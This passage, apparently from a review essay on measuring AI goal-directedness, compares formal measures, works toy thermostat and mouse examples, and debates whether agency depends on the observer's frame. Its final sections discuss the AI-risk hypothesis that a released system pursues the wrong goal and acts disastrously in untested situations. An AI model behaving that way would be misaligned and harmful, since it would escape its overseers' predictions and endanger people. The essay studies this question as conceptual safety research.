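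Jiang also describes an extreme boundary, in which the analyst counts the state of a computer game's random number generator among the things the player observes. Nothing in the game is then random, and the optimal policy is that of a player who knows every future event. Compared with that policy, hardly any real player would appear to be trying to win.

The two columns of the table may describe two different systems, a mouse with a nose and a mouse without one, in which case it is no surprise that their scores differ. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that choosing a boundary may differ in kind from the other choices, because it determines which system the observer is talking about, but they reply that the other three conditions also depend on the frame.

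### The choices side by side

The measures in the earlier sections require the observer to fix different things before they give a result. The table lists these for each measure.

| Measure | Boundary | Variables | Goals allowed | Prior or baseline | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent against device (Orseau) | Inputs and outputs | What a device can react to | A list, or every program | Priors over goals and devices | Those in the record |
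| Optimisation minus complexity (Kosoy) | Inputs and outputs | What the utility function scores | All, at a price in bits | Simple random policies, in a chosen language | Imagined worlds, simple ones first |
| MEG | Which variables are decisions | Target variables | Functions of the targets | Uniform guessing | Those the system meets |
| Causal test (Kenton) | Device alone, or with its makers | Events and mechanisms | Any variable in the graph | Optimal adaptation | Every change to a mechanism |
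| Specification theorem (McGregor) | Inputs and outputs | Actions and readings | Any kind of success, in any world | All other policies | Every sequence of readings |
| Value of information (Kolchinsky) | System and environment | Physical states | Continued existence | Starting distribution | One stretch of time |
| Block-building tests | Model and prompt | Height of the tower | The one in the prompt | Random play and simulated best play | The chosen tasks |
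| Probes | Layer and token | Activations | Those with labelled examples | Guessing | Training and test examples |

A narrow choice in one column often makes up for a broad one in another. McGregor and colleagues allow any goal in any world, so every system has some goal. Kosoy also allows every goal but penalizes complicated ones, so the description language matters more. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow only survival as a goal, which prevents anyone from choosing a goal to fit the system, but they have to choose how long the system should survive.

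### One thermostat, several verdicts

A toy thermostat shows how far apart the results can be. It receives one of two equally likely readings, cold or hot, and can either heat or switch off. It always heats when the room is cold and switches off when the room is hot. This example is only an illustration and appears in no published study, but readers can check its arithmetic by hand.

For the goal of a comfortable room, the thermostat's MEG is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. One can also measure its optimisation in bits by counting policies. The device can respond to each of the two readings in two ways, so there are four deterministic policies. Only one of the four does as well as the thermostat, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits, before subtracting the number of bits needed to state the goal. In most languages, stating "keep the room comfortable" would take more than two bits, so nothing would be left.

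The MEG result of 0.69 nats is one bit, half the result from counting policies, because MEG averages over the readings while the count covers both readings together. If there were ten equally likely readings, a device that made the right choice for each would still score 0.69 nats on MEG, but it would score 10 bits on the count of policies.

The same calculations for the other three ways of wiring the device give:

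| Wiring | MEG for comfort (nats) | Bits before the cost of the goal | Passes the causal test | Uniquely optimal for some goal |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Correct | 0.69 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Backwards | 0.69 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Always heats | 0 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Always off | 0 | 0.4 | No | Yes |

All four devices fail the causal test because their wiring is frozen. They also fail a weaker requirement from *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). Anything that is indifferent between all outcomes counts as a rational agent, so the paper calls something a *non-trivial* agent only if its policy differs between at least two contexts. A frozen device has the same policy in every context. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a group of parts with frozen policies cannot form a non-trivial agent.

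The last column follows from the specification theorem, since all four policies are deterministic.

Comparing agent and device explanations gives yet another result. After five readings of each kind, the odds that the correctly wired thermostat is an agent are 3.3 to 1. They drop to 1 to 1 if the observer's list of devices includes the thermostat's reflex as a single rule.

Small changes to the frame can also reverse these results. If the target variable is whether the heater is on, the correct thermostat's MEG falls from 0.69 to zero, and the MEG of the device that always heats rises from zero to 0.69. This second device is Abel and colleagues' broken thermostat, which gets the maximum score because the goal was made to fit it. If both devices are only ever in cold rooms, they behave identically and no behavioural measure can distinguish them. A system that includes the thermostat's designers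 passes the causal test.

### This cheese, any cheese, or food

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard give what they call granularity as one of their main reasons for rejecting objective measurement. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. In general, they see no way to distinguish a goal with several conditions from the same goal with one more condition, unless somebody has already defined both precisely.

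Some of these questions have answers if the observer tests enough situations. Suppose there is food on one side of a mouse and nothing on the other, and the mouse can smell which side the food is on. It always goes towards cheddar and always goes towards brie. When the food is bread, it goes the right way only half the time. Its MEG for three possible goals is:

| Goal | Tested with cheddar only (nats) | Tested equally often with cheddar, brie and bread (nats) |
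|---|---:|---:|
| That piece of cheddar | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Any cheese | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Any food | 0.69 | 0.24 |

With cheddar alone, the three goals make the same predictions, so the observer can't tell which fits best. With all three foods, "any cheese" clearly scores highest. But the observer had to think to try brie and bread, and had to include "any cheese" among the goals. Without that goal, the highest score would have been 0.24, and the mouse would have seemed only about half as goal-directed.

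However many foods the observer tries, other conditions remain untested. "Any cheese, but only before noon" fits the results as well as "any cheese" until somebody repeats the test in the afternoon. Until then, Kosoy's penalty would sensibly favour the shorter goal, but this only breaks the tie and doesn't show which goal the mouse has.

Other distinctions may be beyond any test of behaviour. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that there are seven biscuits in a jar but not that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the world, so a framework based only on which actions would be best in that state treats them as one. Such differences might show up in a person's delays and errors, but McGregor and colleagues expect that modelling them would take a lot of additional machinery.

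### Whether relative means arbitrary

Rajcic and Søgaard's more general argument starts from Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified whenever it predicts the system's behaviour well. If so, several different attributions can be equally valid, each in its own context. A measurement then shows how well the system fits a particular modelling framework, not a property the system has by itself.

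One can accept all of this and still call the result objective. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Velocity is always relative to something, but two people who use the same reference frame will measure the same value unless one of them makes a mistake. In the same way, the thermostat's 0.69 nats is a fact about the thermostat, the two readings, the goal of comfort and a baseline of random guessing. Orseau and colleagues defend their own definition with a similar argument.

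In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Jack Koch extends this point from agents to concepts in general, such as trees. How well a given encoding of a pattern predicts the observations is an objective matter of information theory.

An experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues shows what we can determine once we fix the frame. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen has preferences about their own country's pollution and suffers from the world total. To test whether each country behaves like a single agent with preferences of the same form, the researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating the countries as the only players.

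When the median vote decided the outcome, these predictions had 88.6% less error than assuming that nothing would change. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a voting rule designed to give people a reason to vote honestly, the reduction was 95.0%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9.3% worse than assuming no change. Part of that failure may come from the random choice, which makes any outcome hard to predict. Still, all three tests used the same frame, and the data could have contradicted the predictions in any of them, as they did when a random citizen decided.

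The comparison with velocity fails when converting between frames. Anyone who knows the passenger's speed relative to the train, and the train's speed relative to the track, can add them to get the passenger's speed relative to the track. Similarly, in classical decision theory, two utility functions that represent the same preferences between lotteries differ only in their scale and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. McGregor and colleagues find no such simple relation between the different sets of goals and beliefs that an observer could attribute to a system from its behaviour. Several sets may fit equally well and still be completely different in character. They regard this as a strength of their framework because it reflects the observer's freedom in applying the intentional stance, but it also means that knowing the result in one frame may be of little help in working out the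 result in another.

In special cases, researchers have found ways to convert one description of a system into another. Kenton and colleagues suggested that an actor and a critic, which their method identifies as two agents, could also count as one agent whose goal is reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a faithful summary of the two-agent model. Each intervention in the single-agent model corresponds to one in the two-agent model that gives the same distribution of outcomes. The two descriptions are compatible in this case, so an analyst can use whichever is more convenient.

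It therefore seems too strong to call the choice of frame "arbitrary", as Abel and colleagues do. They show that somebody has to choose, but not that all choices are equally good. They suggest that Dennett's stance could become a rule for selecting frames by how well they predict or explain, though they leave open which rules are defensible. Rajcic and Søgaard are also less opposed to measurement than their conclusion suggests. They don't object to using these measures as one tool among others, as long as researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions hold.

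### What is left of the argument about AI risk

If agency is relative to an observer, it is unclear how to understand the warning that AI systems may become dangerous agents. Koch thinks people should ask how well the intentional stance will predict AI systems, given what the observer knows, instead of whether the systems will be agents. On this view, a language model is an agent under a particular prompt if it acts like one and nobody can predict it equally well in another way. Someone who understood its mechanism perfectly could predict it without mentioning goals, and would no longer need to see it as an agent.

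Rohin Shah, in a comment on Koch's essay, mostly agrees with this as an account of what people mean by "agent", but doubts that it can support the case for AI risk. That case depends on the prediction that a system will do something new and disastrous after its release, which people usually expect because they think the system will be pursuing the wrong goal. On Koch's account, however, saying that a system is pursuing a goal only means that its behaviour can be reliably predicted from that goal. Such predictions have held in the situations people have observed, none of which involved human extinction. Shah asks why they should continue to hold in a situation where they imply extinction. He argues that anyone who accepts Koch's definition has to conclude that the risk was never really about agency, and has to support the prediction of disaster with something else, such as how the system works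 inside, what kinds of solution its training favours, or trends across many systems.

Koch replied that an observer could also require the intentional stance's predictions to hold in new situations. This would take further assumptions about the system's internal workings, which Koch accepts the stance doesn't supply. But it would still clarify that people need to find out which features of an AI system's mechanism would make a description in terms of goals hold in new conditions. Shah agreed.

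Their exchange concerns the last column of the comparison table. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, MEG covers only the situations a system meets, whereas the argument about risk concerns situations nobody has tested. An observer who states the frame honestly will therefore often have to say that it excludes the situation people most want to know about.

Richard Ngo and Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether to look for the missing information inside the system. Ngo objected that Dennett's method works only for an observer who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about one another, but whether that knowledge extends to a neural network with a trillion parameters is what a theory of agency should explain. Shimi answered that goals have a special structure, such as being short to describe, so there aren't that many to consider.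 But he agreed that the intentional stance gives no way to calculate how goal-directed a system is.

Shimi wanted a definition of goal-directedness based on behaviour alone. He argued that if someone would act exactly the same when angry as when pretending to be angry, the difference does not matter for predicting whether they will throw a punch. Two systems that behave identically in every possible situation should therefore count as equally goal-directed, whatever is inside them. He acknowledged that nobody could ever know a system's behaviour so completely.

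Ngo saw this as a problem. One of AlphaGo's networks, which doesn't search ahead, would be hard to distinguish from the full system just by watching them play. But knowing which one searches is very useful for predicting their moves in positions nobody has seen. He compared worrying about Shimi's imagined pair of identical systems to worrying, while building a rocket, about whether the concept of length works at the speed of light. An engineer doesn't need to settle that to know whether the engine is longer than a door handle.

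After further discussion, Shimi still preferred behaviour but found his case much less settled than he had thought. He agreed that a complete formal account of goal-directedness seems impossible, and hoped at best for a partial order, in which some pairs of systems have no ranking. López-Díaz and Gershenson also arrange living and artificial systems in a partial order. Even the four thermostats would need a partial order, because the device with its wires crossed is more goal-directed than the one that always heats by MEG, but less so by the count of policies.
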